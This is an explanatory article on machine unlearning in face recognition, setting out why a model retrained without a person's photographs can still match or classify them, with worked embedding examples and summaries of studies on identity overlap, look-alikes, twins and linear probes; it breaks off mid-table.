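# Why a model may still recognise a person after their images are deleted, and what tests of deletion can show

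## What is deleted when a person's images are removed, and what can "recognise" mean?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to check whether they show the same person. Its models are trained on collections of millions of photographs, mostly gathered from the web, and people who find their photographs in such a collection sometimes ask for them to be removed. The field of machine unlearning addresses these requests by looking for ways to change a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it.

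Suppose a woman finds forty of her photographs in a company's training set and asks the company to remove them. The company deletes all forty, discards its model and trains a new one from scratch on the remaining photographs. Someone then gives the new model two pictures of her taken years apart, neither of which was in any training set, and the model classifies them as the same person.

This can happen even if the company did everything it promised. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran something close to this experiment to measure how much face matchers' test scores depend on people who appear in both the training set and the test. They searched MS1MV2, a large set of celebrity photographs, for people who also appear in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person. They then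 trained six matchers with those people in the training set and again without them, keeping the size of the set about equal. The matcher trained with a method called CosFace classified 99.78 per cent of LFW pairs correctly with the test people in its training data and 99.75 per cent without them. Two of the six matchers did very slightly better without them. The difference was larger on harder photographs. With artificial masks drawn over the faces, the CosFace figure fell from 90.38 to 89.37 per cent. But fewer than half of the people in the test were in MS1MV2 to begin with, so the loss for the people removed was probably larger than these averages, perhaps double.

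### What deletion changes

The training data are the examples from which a model learns, here photographs labelled with the person they show. A deletion request divides the training set D into a forget set F, which holds the data to be deleted, and a retain set R, which holds everything else. If A is the training procedure, the original model is A(D), and a model trained from scratch on R alone is A(R), the retrained reference. An unlearning algorithm starts from A(D) and is meant to produce a model that cannot be told apart from A(R). Training involves chance (random starting values, the order in which images come up), so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines unlearning by comparing the whole range of models that unlearning and retraining could each produce, rather than two individual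 models.

The company in the example used exact retraining. The forty photographs cannot have influenced the new model's parameters, because they were not used to train it. Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, calls this the gold standard but generally impractical for large models, since every deletion request would require a full training run. SISA, an exact method that needs less computation, divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and retrains only the models whose shards contained the deleted data.

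Approximate unlearning keeps the trained model and adjusts its parameters, for instance by training it further to raise its error on the forget set. Writers differ on whether the term implies a theoretical guarantee. Zakharov uses it for methods without one, while Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe "inexact unlearning" as a family of methods with a proof, under stated assumptions, that the result resembles a retrained model.

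All this effort is necessary because a model stores information differently from a database. An engineer can delete the woman's row from a customer database without touching any other row. A face recognition model consists of millions of numerical parameters. Each training photograph shifts many of them slightly, and the next photograph shifts the same ones again, so no parameter or group of parameters holds her face. As Bogen and colleagues point out, engineers can find and delete an item in the training dataset, but they have no clean way to locate its effect in the model afterwards, so "removing" data in practice usually means building another model.

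Removal also covers only the data that someone can list. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a text generator that is retrained after every training example containing a certain phone number has been deleted. It may still produce that number, because it has learned from other numbers how phone numbers are formed. Stopping the output is a separate goal called suppression, which means altering a model so that it fails on a chosen person, regardless of its training data. The woman asked for removal, and whether she was also entitled to suppression is a question for deletion law.

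### How two photographs match

A face recognition model converts each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and is trained to give similar lists to photographs of the same person. Real embeddings often have 512 numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the woman's two photographs give (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a stranger's photograph gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which for lists scaled to length one, as these are, is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Her two photographs score 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, and her first photograph and the stranger's score 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. In verification, the system decides whether two images match by accepting any pair that reaches a threshold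 chosen by the operator, such as 0.5.

In practice, the similarity scores for photographs of the same person and of different people overlap. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) measured these scores for ArcFace, a widely used model, on photographs of celebrities. Pairs showing the same person averaged 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and pairs showing different people averaged 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Because of the overlap, every threshold accepts some pairs showing different people or rejects some showing the same person.

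Two rates describe the trade-off in setting the threshold. Suppose the system compares 100 pairs of images that show the same person and 10,000 pairs that show different people, and accepts 95 of the first and 1 of the second as matches. Its true-match rate is 95 per cent and its false-match rate is 1 in 10,000. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. A true-match rate means little without the false-match rate, because a system that accepted every pair would have a true-match rate of 100 per cent.

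Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Damnatio Memoriae*, trained a model on 100,000 people and kept others out of training. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, the true-match rate was 100 per cent (to three decimal places) for people in the training set and 98.8 per cent for people outside it. Those rates come from comparing a photograph with an average of several photographs of the person. When one photograph was compared with another, the rate for people outside the training set was 91.2 per cent.

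To name the person in a photograph, the system also needs a gallery, a stored collection of enrolled people, each with a name or number and a template, which is an embedding computed from one or more of their photographs. Identification means searching the gallery for the best match to a new photograph. It is harder than verification because each search makes many comparisons. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, one search through a gallery of 10,000 strangers produces about one false match on average. Identification therefore has its own error rates, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation by the US standards institute, defines as depending on both the number of people enrolled and the threshold.

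Öztürk and colleagues searched a gallery of more than 50,000 people, using a threshold that let through only 1 in 10,000 faces of people not in the gallery. The model correctly identified 90.2 per cent of photographs of people in its training set and 74.4 per cent of photographs of people outside it. These were different groups of people, so the gap does not cleanly measure how deletion would affect any one person. Still, absence from training seems to reduce accuracy much more in a large search than in a comparison of two pictures.

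### Other abilities that go by the same name

The woman's case is an example of linking, in which the model matched two photographs it was given without identifying her. People also use "recognise" for at least three other abilities, each of which depends on different data.

| Ability | What the training data must contain | What else the system must have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming a person from a fixed list | Labelled photographs of that person | Nothing |
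| Linking two photographs | Photographs of many people, not necessarily this one | A second photograph or a stored template; a gallery if the result is to be a name |
| Predicting a trait, such as age | Photographs of many people with some indication of the trait | Nothing |
| Connecting a face to a name or to facts | Photographs of that person with text that names or describes them | No face gallery; sometimes a list of candidate names |

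A fixed-list classifier has one output for each person it can name. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) describes one with 200 outputs, trained on 400 photographs of each of 200 people, where the forget set is all of one person's photographs. A classifier retrained on the other 199 people has no examples from which to learn that person's name, so it will label their photograph with someone else's name. However, its internal features can contain information that its outputs don't show. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), image classifiers retrained without certain classes scored 0 per cent on those classes, yet a simple classifier fitted to their internal features identified the same classes about 97 per cent of the time in some of the tests. At least some of the models had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may account for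 part of that result.

Imputation is guessing a person's traits from patterns in the population, without any record of that person. For example, a model that has learned from other people's photographs what fifty-year-olds look like will often guess about the right age for a fifty-year-old whose images were deleted. Face embeddings support such guesses even when the model was trained only to tell people apart. Rubab and colleagues fitted a simple linear map from face embeddings to those of CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match web images with their captions. They then searched a set of faces with phrases such as "an old person". With the best-matched face model, the searches scored 0.765 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.767 for CLIP's own image embeddings and 0.289 for a random map.

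CLIP can also match a face to a name, and its success depends heavily on how many named photographs of that person are in its training data. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) trained versions of CLIP on 2.8 million captioned images, with a fixed number of named photographs added for each of 100 celebrities. They gave each model up to 30 photographs of a celebrity and 1,000 candidate names, tried 21 phrasings of the caption, and counted a success if the right name was the most frequent prediction under at least one phrasing. The method succeeded for more than 95 per cent of the celebrities when the training data included 75 named photographs of each, for about two in three with 10, and for about one in four with a single photograph. For 100 other celebrities, whose named photographs the researchers had kept out of the training data, it succeeded less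 than 1.8 per cent of the time.

Fame has a similar effect on the publicly available CLIP. Rubab and colleagues used the number of pictures a person has in LFW as a rough guide to how often that person appears on the web. They found that CLIP named 16 per cent of photographs of people with one picture in LFW and 87 per cent for people with more than fifty. Models can also link faces to facts as well as names, and can do so for private people as well as celebrities. *DP^2-VL* (2026) sets up a test with about 25 photographs for each of 70 people. It uses some to fine-tune a vision-language model (train it further on a small new set) and the rest to check whether the model then links those faces to personal facts.

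Hintersdorf and colleagues used names for membership inference, which means inferring from a model's behaviour whether a particular image, or any image of a particular person, was in its training data. Attribute inference means using a model to infer a characteristic of a person, such as age or health status.

### Correlated features and plainer causes

When a properly retrained model still links the woman's photographs, it is using correlated features, which are learned from other people's data but also describe her. Her jaw, brow and hairline each resemble those of many people in the retain set, and a model trained to tell those people apart measures the same things in her face. Exact retraining removes memorisation, which is the part of a model's performance on an example that depends on that example having been in the training data, but it does not remove correlated features.

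But residual recognition, meaning that a model still correctly matches, classifies or describes a person whose images were deleted, often has a more ordinary cause. Anyone looking into a case like hers should rule out such causes first.

The company may have missed some of her photographs. Training sets usually keep each person's pictures in one folder, but the sorting is poor. Wu and colleagues matched 2,009 people from LFW to 2,195 folders in MS1MV2. There were more folders than people mostly because some people's pictures were split across several folders with different identity numbers. Arnold Schwarzenegger had at least three, so deleting one would have left the others in the retain set.

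A search for the woman's name will also miss any copy of her photograph filed under someone else's name. In *Double Trouble?*, Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024) searched a face dataset of 6,464,016 images for exact and near duplicates, such as slightly altered copies. They found that 885,476 images had at least one duplicate, and 166,117 of these were in groups of duplicates that spanned more than one person's label. Some of these matches were false, because the count came before a check that the faces were alike. After that check and some further sorting, the researchers still removed 531,018 images.

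Other people also upload pictures of her. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data subject, the person in a picture, from the data uploader, who put it online and may have done so without the subject's knowledge. The paper examines CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion web images with captions. The opt-out tool leaves it to individuals to discover that they are in the set and to find the entries. Searching by face would help, but it would not find every picture. Hong and colleagues estimate that the software CommonPool's makers used to detect and blur faces missed at least 100 million of them.

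Sometimes the photographs were used at an earlier stage of training. Developers often start from a pretrained backbone, a general model that someone else has trained, and fine-tune it on their own data. If the woman's pictures were in the backbone's training set, a company that repeats only the fine-tuning has not retrained without her. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approximate unlearning method in two vision-language models to real faces learned in pretraining and to invented people added by fine-tuning. Knowledge of the invented people collapsed within the first pass over the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. The experiment did not involve retraining, but it gives a reason to ask at which stage a model learned a face before judging any attempt to remove it.

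Finally, her template may still be in the gallery. Templates are stored outside the model, so retraining does not remove them. A company that changes models will normally have to recompute its templates from stored photographs, but those may still include hers. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that the old linked templates need to be deleted even when a model has been altered specifically to stop recognising someone. Deleting her template is ordinary database work, since the company can find her row and erase it. A search will then no longer return her name, but the model can still match two new photographs of her.

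## How can a model recognise a face it was never trained on?

A retrained model can match the woman's photographs because it has learned correlated features from other people's faces. How well those features work on someone new depends on how developers train the model and whose photographs they use.

### Training on other people

The backbone is the neural network in the model that turns a photograph into an embedding. To train it, developers attach a classification head, which holds one list of numbers for each person in the training set. Each list is as long as an embedding and defines a direction, and by the end of training, embeddings of that person's photographs should point in that direction. With 512 numbers per list and 100,000 people, the head has about 51 million numbers.

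In each step of training, the backbone computes the embedding of a photograph, and the head computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and every person's direction. A formula called the loss combines these similarities into a single number, which is small if the embedding is close to the right person's direction and far from all the others. An optimisation program then adjusts the backbone and the head slightly to reduce the loss.

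Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, proposed a loss that remains in wide use. For one photograph of person y, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The angle between the photograph's embedding and person y's direction is $\theta_y$, so $\cos\theta_y$ is their cosine similarity. For any other person j in the training set, $\theta_j$ is the corresponding angle, and the sum runs over all these other people. The fixed scale s magnifies differences between similarities. To make the task harder, the formula subtracts a fixed margin m from the right person's similarity only. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works like a probability that the photograph shows person y. Its negative logarithm, L, is near 0 when the fraction is near 1 and grows as the fraction shrinks. Training lowers the average of L over all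 the photographs.

The margin makes the training task harder than just sorting the training photographs by person. Öztürk and colleagues used s = 64 and m = 0.4. Suppose the training set has only two people, and a photograph has a similarity of 0.7 to the right person's direction and 0.5 to the other's. The head already classifies the photograph correctly, so without a margin the loss would be about 0.000003, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. The margin lowers the 0.7 to 0.3, below the other person's 0.5, and the loss rises to 12.8. The loss comes close to zero only when the similarity to the right direction exceeds the other by clearly more than 0.4. Training therefore groups photographs of one person in a tight cluster, with wide gaps between different people's clusters. Researchers call CosFace and related losses angular-margin losses.

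After training, developers remove the head and deploy only the backbone. The head contained the only numbers assigned to particular people, so a deployed face matcher has no direction for the woman even before she asks for deletion. It recognises her as it does everyone else, by comparing two embeddings.

### Why the features fit a new face

One reason is that the network describes every person, including someone new, as a combination of features that many people share. It has to do this because a space of 512 dimensions has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, far too few to give each of 100,000 people a feature of their own.

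Training also teaches the network which differences to ignore. Two photographs of the same man may differ in lighting, pose, expression and age, and the loss stays high until the network gives them similar embeddings. A shadow changes other people's faces in much the same way as it changes his, so the network can ignore it in faces it has never seen. Zakharov therefore expects a person's embeddings to form a compact cluster even if the model was never trained on that person, and argues that most unlearning methods are of no use against this kind of recognition.

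An experiment on moles suggests how general the features a face matcher uses are. Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, took twelve photographs of an actress with a visible mark below her left eye, edited out the mark, and compared each edited picture with its original. The two embeddings were almost the same. The result was the same for two other people with visible marks. A mole in a particular place would be an excellent clue to one person's identity but useless for identifying nearly everyone else, and the matcher they tested made almost no use of it. Part of the reason may be that developers usually train on mirror images as well as originals, so a mark appears on the left cheek in some images and on the right in others. But when Zang and colleagues retrained the matcher without mirror images, it still could not use the actress's mark.

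The arithmetic is easy to follow with embeddings of three numbers. Suppose that training on other people has tied the first number to the width of the face, the second to the depth of the brow and the third to the length of the jaw. (Real features seldom have such tidy meanings.) The woman is not in the training set. Her two new photographs give (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.75, 0.28), another person's photograph gives (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the threshold is 0.7. All three lists have length one, give or take rounding, and their cosine similarities are:

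- Her first and second photographs: 0.36 + 0.60 + 0 = 0.96
- Her first photograph and the other person's: 0.48 + 0 + 0 = 0.48
- Her second photograph and the other person's: 0.48 + 0 + 0.168 = 0.65

A model can match two photographs of a woman to each other, and not to another person's, without having been trained on any images of her. To use the depth of her brow to do this, it needs training data in which people's brows differ in depth.

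If everyone in the training set had had the same brow, training would not have led the network to measure it. Without the second number, and with the lists rescaled to length one, her two photographs score 0.91 with each other. The other person's photograph scores 0.80 with her first and 0.98 with her second. All three pairs pass the threshold, so the model can no longer tell the two people apart. Recognising someone new therefore depends on whether the people in the training set differed from one another in the ways that the new person differs from them.

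### How well it works on people outside the training set

Öztürk and colleagues made the most direct measurement. They trained a 34-layer network with the CosFace loss on 100,000 of the 205,990 people in WebFace4M, a collection of about 4.2 million web photographs. The model never trained on the other 105,990 people, so for each of them it is a stand-in for the retrained reference.

The researchers then tested three groups of 1,000 people. The "retain" group was in the training set, and the "test" and "forget" groups were not. The "forget" group is named for a later stage of the study, in which the researchers altered the model to make it fail on those people. The rates below were measured before that stage. The researchers used another 35,850 people from outside the training set to set the thresholds, which allow 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons, or 1 wrong name in 10,000 searches for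 someone outside the gallery.

| Group | In the training set? | True-match rate in verification | Photographs correctly identified in a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retain | Yes | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| Test | No | 98.8% | 74.4% |
| Forget | No | 91.2% | 85.0% or 67.6%, depending on the template |

The 7.6-point gap between the test people (98.8 per cent) and the forget people (91.2 per cent) probably reflects harder comparisons for the forget people, since both groups were left out of training. Only the retain and test people had averaged templates, which smooth out the oddities of single pictures. The researchers also removed near-copies, such as frames from the same burst, for the forget people, but do not describe doing so for the other two groups. The 1.2-point gap between the retain people (100.0 per cent) and the test people is a better guide to the effect of training, although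 it also compares different people.

The woman's case involves two single pictures taken years apart, so it is most like the comparisons in which the model accepted 91.2 per cent of pairs. At a looser false-match rate of 1 in 100, the model accepted 98.5 per cent of those pairs. Öztürk and colleagues do not report a single-photograph rate for people in the training set, so how far the rate would drop for someone like her is unknown.

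The search results also depend on the photographs used to build each template. The higher figure for the forget people comes from templates built on 80 per cent of each person's photographs, and the lower one from templates built on the remaining 20 per cent. None of these people were in the training data, yet the two figures differ by 17 points, slightly more than the 16 points between the retain and test groups. A company that deletes a person from its training data but keeps many good photographs of them in its gallery may still recognise them almost as well.

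The training set mattered more when the researchers repeated the tests with two vision transformers, a different type of network from the first. Verification results hardly changed, at 98.2 and 98.7 per cent for the test people. But in searches, the larger transformer identified 100.0 per cent of photographs of people it had trained on and only 70.2 per cent of photographs of the test people.

A model has more trouble recognising people outside its training data in a search, because searches need a stricter threshold. The gallery in this study held about 53,000 people, so allowing one wrong name in 10,000 searches means roughly one false match in 500 million comparisons. The gap between people in the training data and people outside it can be much smaller when a search has no threshold and just returns the best match. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in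 Face Recognition Training Data*, ran such a search with ArcFace among more than a million images of other people. ArcFace ranked the right person first for 79.7 per cent of photographs of people in its training data and 75.7 per cent of photographs of people outside it. The gap was about 1 percentage point for men and 7 for women, and the study does not explain why they differ.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a model's measured accuracy depends on being tested on people it was trained on, and how this changes as the match threshold rises. The model was trained on WebFace42M, which covers about two million people, and tested on MS1MV3, a celebrity collection. About 89 per cent of the people in MS1MV3 also appeared to be in WebFace42M. The researchers removed those people from the test and measured the same model again on the remaining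 10,102. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, the true-match rate fell from 99.5 to 98.4 per cent. At 1 in a million, the level at which NIST reports results for visa and border photographs, it fell from 98.6 to 80.9 per cent. Removing the same number of people at random made almost no difference.

The scores for pairs of different people help to explain this pattern. Whether or not the model had trained on the people, 99.9 per cent of pairs scored below about 0.15. Only the highest-scoring pairs differed. One pair in a million scored above 0.31 for people in the training set, and above 0.53 for people outside it. Training on someone thus seems to help the model mainly in distinguishing her from the few people who look most like her, and to make little difference in separating her from other strangers.

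Those few people matter because they determine the threshold. To hold false matches among outsiders to one in a million, Dai and colleagues had to raise the threshold from 0.34 to 0.53, and many true matches then failed. When they left it at 0.34, the true-match rate for the outsiders was 95.3 per cent. An operator who deletes one person is unlikely to reset the threshold for everyone, so the rate for that person is probably nearer to 95.3 per cent than to 80.9. The lower threshold also allows more false matches between that person and their closest look-alikes.

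These gaps may be too large. Celebrities who are missing from a collection of two million people may have fewer and worse photographs. Some of the closest pairs of "different" people may also be one person under two labels. Dai and colleagues found 603 pairs of labels among the outsiders that scored above 0.70 and merged them, but any duplicates that scored lower would have stayed in and raised the threshold.

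The choice of photographs can matter even more than the choice of people. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues used 150,000 people whom they had screened for absence from a model's training set. At a false-match rate of 1 in a million, the model missed 18.5 per cent of true matches when they used four random photographs of each person, but only 0.85 per cent when they used the first four on file, which tend to resemble one another.

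Wu and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different people by training matchers with and without the same people. Leaving the people out barely affected accuracy on ordinary LFW photographs, but it lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2 points on photographs with digital noise designed to cause matching errors. However, LFW has only 3,000 pairs of different people, far too few to measure a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, let alone 1 in a million. The missing experiment would combine the two designs by retraining without certain people and then testing those same people at a strict threshold.

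### Look-alikes, relatives and the range of faces

When the retrained model matches the woman's photographs, it may be relying on the whole range of faces in the retain set, or mainly on a few people who resemble her, such as a sister. If it relies on the whole range, removing any one person will change little, but if it relies mainly on close look-alikes, the effect of deletion will vary a lot with who else is in the data.

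Most of the evidence favours broad coverage, though some of it fits both accounts. In Öztürk and Marcel (2026), *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, the equal error rate of one type of model on unseen people fell from 34.2 per cent with 1,000 people in the training set to 2.5 per cent with 100,000 and 1.6 per cent with all 205,990. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where missed matches and false matches are equally common.) The researchers chose the additional people at random, so few can have been relatives of anyone in the test. But a larger training set also contains more look-alikes. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, a photograph of an average person will match about ten strangers in a set of 100,000 and about 200 in one of two million. More people also meant more photographs, which may themselves have lowered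 the error rate.

Dai and colleagues took 4,000 people from WebFace42M and, for each, searched for the most similar other person among the remaining two million. The typical best match had a similarity score of 0.40, and the highest was 0.54. In their test on 150,000 people, which used a similar matcher, random photographs of the same person averaged 0.60. Even in a very large collection, then, most people's closest match is less like them than their own photographs are like one another. Models still recognise most people they were not trained on, which suggests that a near-perfect double is not necessary. It is less clear whether the 200 or so partial look-alikes make a special contribution.

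Dai and colleagues tested one model on real people outside its training set and on computer-generated faces. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, it found 93.5 per cent of the true matches among the real people and 65.1 per cent among the generated faces. A natural explanation is that the generated faces were less like those the model was trained on, although the generated pictures may also vary more from one to the next.

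The same reasoning implies that a retrained model will do worse on a deleted person whose ethnic group or age group is rare in the retain set. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Öztürk and Marcel varied the number of people in training but not the demographic mix. Dulhanty and Wong point to audits that found commercial systems less accurate for women with darker skin, but these audits cannot show how much of the difference comes from the mix of people in the training set. The closest evidence to a direct test concerns appearance rather than ethnicity or age. Zang and colleagues cite work on sunglasses and facial hair in which accuracy improved noticeably once at least 20 per cent of the people in the training set had the feature.

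Identical twins are the extreme case of resemblance. Zang and colleagues describe a 2022 evaluation in which NIST set each algorithm's threshold to accept 1 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people as the same person. At that threshold, most algorithms accepted one twin as the other 98 or 99 per cent of the time, and the best did so about half the time. NIST also reported that algorithms could not tell same-sex fraternal twins apart, although these twins are genetically no closer than other siblings.

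Zang and colleagues tested twelve matchers on photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins, using a threshold chosen for twins. The matchers were 73 to 77 per cent accurate at telling whether two images showed the same person or one person and their twin, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy varied widely between pairs of twins. One of the better matchers scored above 90 per cent on 17 of the 80 pairs and below 60 per cent on 7. People do better when they have time. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, 25 volunteers averaged 93 per cent on a different set of twin photographs, often relying on moles and freckles, which matchers do not use.

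In the three-number example, a twin might have the embedding (0.6, 0.7, 0.39). It scores 0.92 with the woman's first photograph and 0.99 with her second. The second score is higher than the 0.96 between her own two photographs. If the twin's images stayed in the retain set, training would continue to shape the region of the embedding space where the woman's face falls, almost as if her own images were still there. Deleting her images would then do almost nothing to help her avoid recognition.

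Training pushes a model to tell identical twins apart only if both are in the training set under separate names. Deleting one twin's photographs might therefore leave the model able to match her own photographs to each other but more likely to confuse her with her sister. This is an inference from how training works, and it could be wrong. Zang and colleagues' results don't settle it. Some of the twins in their test were probably in the training data and others almost certainly were not, but the researchers did not compare the two groups. Identical twins account for only 3 or 4 in every 1,000 births, and Zang and colleagues put them at far below 1 per cent of the people in a typical training set, so they expected twins to have little effect on the matchers.

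Unrelated people who look as alike as twins seem to be unusual. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) trained a network on photographs of twins to measure how alike two faces are. According to Zang and colleagues, it found such pairs to be "quite rare" in the collections it examined. So a twin or double in the training set cannot be the usual reason why models recognise people they were not trained on. No published experiment seems to have removed people with a milder resemblance, such as siblings, cousins or chance look-alikes, from the training set and measured what happens. A fair test would remove the woman's fifty nearest look-alikes, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained without fifty people chosen at random.

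## What does a classifier retrained without the data still get right?

A face matcher has no list of people, so after retraining it can still compare photographs of anyone, but a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Its accuracy on a deleted person's photographs depends mainly on whether any training images with the right label remain. If the labels are age groups, thousands of photographs of other people still have the woman's label. If the labels are names, deleting all forty of her photographs leaves no photographs with her label.

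### When other people share the label

Researchers used to test unlearning mostly by removing a whole category, such as every picture of a car, from a simple image collection. Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, objected that a person who asks for deletion seldom makes up a whole category. They built two sets of face photographs whose labels are unrelated to identity. MUFAC has more than 13,000 photographs from South Korea, sorted into eight age groups. MUCAC has 30,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled as male or female, old or young, and smiling or not. Nobody in the forget set appears in the retain set or the test photographs.

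Choi and Na trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each dataset and then retrained it without the people in the forget set. The retrained model chose the right age group for 48.8 per cent of MUFAC's test photographs, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. On MUCAC, it averaged 81.4 per cent over the three labels, where random guessing would give 50 per cent.

These figures are for test photographs, but the figures for the forget set should be close, because the retrained model has never seen the people in either group. Another of Choi and Na's results supports this. They trained a second classifier to tell the forget set from photographs of people outside the training data, using only the size of the age model's errors. It was right 71 per cent of the time with the original model's errors and 54 per cent with the retrained model's, where guessing would give 50.

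The original models did better on the same test photographs, at 59.5 and 88.5 per cent. They had not trained on the test people either, so memorisation of those people cannot explain the difference. The retrained models were probably worse at judging everyone because they had fewer people to learn from.

Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning*, measured accuracy on the deleted images. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They removed 100 random pictures from one category, retrained a ResNet-18 classifier without them, and repeated this for each category. On average, the retrained classifier correctly classified 86.9 per cent of the deleted pictures and 85.3 per cent of the test pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the figures were 81.3 and 81.0 per cent.

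A retrained model handles a deleted picture like any other picture it wasn't trained on. This also holds when many pictures are deleted. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training pictures, and the retrained models classified 94.5 per cent of the deleted pictures correctly, compared with 94.3 per cent of test pictures.

Niu and colleagues also tested a classifier that names 100 celebrities from their faces. They deleted 50 photographs of one celebrity, left that celebrity's other photographs in the retain set, and retrained. Across ten celebrities, the retrained models correctly named 90.7 per cent of the deleted photographs, ranging from 81 to 98 per cent. The same would happen if a company deleted some of the woman's photographs but missed the rest.

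A good unlearning method should therefore leave many of the deleted images correctly classified. Niu and colleagues call a deleted image "easy" if the retrained model would still get it right and "hard" if it would not. The trouble is that nobody knows which are which without retraining. Their method, Twin Machine Unlearning, estimates it by setting up a second unlearning problem whose answer is already known:

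1. Fine-tune the original model on the test images to produce a "twin". The original model never trained on those images, so it can serve as the twin's retrained reference.
2. Mark each test image as easy if the original model classifies it correctly, and as hard otherwise.
3. Train a small classifier to predict these marks from three clues: how close the image is to its nearest neighbours in the retained data, how readily a tiny alteration changes its label, and how quickly a fresh network learns it.
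4. Use that classifier to sort the real forget set, and then train the original model to fail only on the images it marks as hard.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting model classified 90.8 per cent of the deleted pictures correctly, compared with about 87 per cent for the model retrained without them. Assigning random labels to the deleted pictures reduced accuracy on them to 0 per cent, which is much further from the retrained model's result, although it looks like more thorough deletion. Training the original model further on only the remaining pictures left accuracy on the deleted ones at 100 per cent. The roughly 13-point difference between that and the retrained model's accuracy came from memorisation.

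The sorting step adds less than its accuracy suggests. The small classifier marked about 89 per cent of the deleted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but marking every picture as easy would have been correct for about 87 per cent. Most of the improvement over random labelling probably comes from leaving most of the deleted pictures alone.

### When the label disappears with the data

Suppose the labels are names and the company deletes every photograph of the woman. A fixed-list classifier retrained without her can only label her photographs with other people's names, so its accuracy on them is zero.

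The wrong label a retrained classifier gives depends on what the deleted class looks like. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that CIFAR-10 classifiers retrained without automobiles tended to label them as trucks. To measure this, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny trained a simple classifier to tell trucks from the other remaining categories using only the retrained model's "truck" score, then applied it to the "truck" scores of automobile images. It classified 89.6 per cent of them as trucks. The same procedure classified 73.9 per cent of handwritten 8s as 3s when the model was trained without 8s, and 75.0 per cent of beavers as shrews when the model was trained without beavers.

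Approximate unlearning often fails to reproduce this. SalUn, a widely used method, assigns random labels to the forget set and updates only the parameters that matter most for it. After SalUn, the procedure classified just 5.2 per cent of automobiles as trucks. The model no longer produced the label "automobile", but it also rarely made the mistake that a model trained without automobiles would make.

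A name classifier retrained without the woman's photographs would presumably give them the names of people who look like her. If most of them got the same wrong name, an observer could use that name to group them, even though the model has no output for her. These experiments used digits, animals and vehicles, so they have not shown this for faces.

### Probing the features

A classifier's last layer scores each label with a weighted sum of the features, the numbers that the backbone produces from an image. If accuracy on a deleted class is zero, the features may not distinguish that class from others, or they may distinguish it but the last layer does not use the difference.

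A linear probe separates these possibilities. The tester freezes the backbone, discards the last layer and trains a new one on images of every class, including labelled images of the deleted class. The tester then measures accuracy on fresh images of that class. A common way to refit the last layer is ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

$$W = \left(\sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \sum_i \phi_i y_i^{\top}$$

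Here $\phi_i$ is the feature list for image i, and $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other label. The number λ keeps the weights from growing too large, and I is the identity matrix. W is the new set of weights, and the backbone does not change.

Suppose a model trained on classes A and C has only two features. Images of A have features (1, 0) and images of C have (0, 1). The score for A is the first number and the score for C is the second. Images of a deleted class B happen to have features (0.7, 0.7), so they score 0.7 for both A and C, and the model can only label them A or C. Adding an output for B, whose score is the first number plus the second, minus 0.5, lets the model get all three classes right. An image of B scores 0.9 on this output, above its 0.7 for A and C. An image of A or C scores 0.5 on it, below the 1 it scores for its own class. The labelled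 images of B supplied the new output's two weights and offset, but the features that distinguish B came entirely from training on A and C.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on real images in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. They removed the digit 3 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; one class from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures; and cats from CIFAR-10. In each case they retrained five times with different random starting values and refitted the last layer on all classes.

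| Deleted class | Original model | Original, last layer refitted | Retrained model | Retrained, last layer refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
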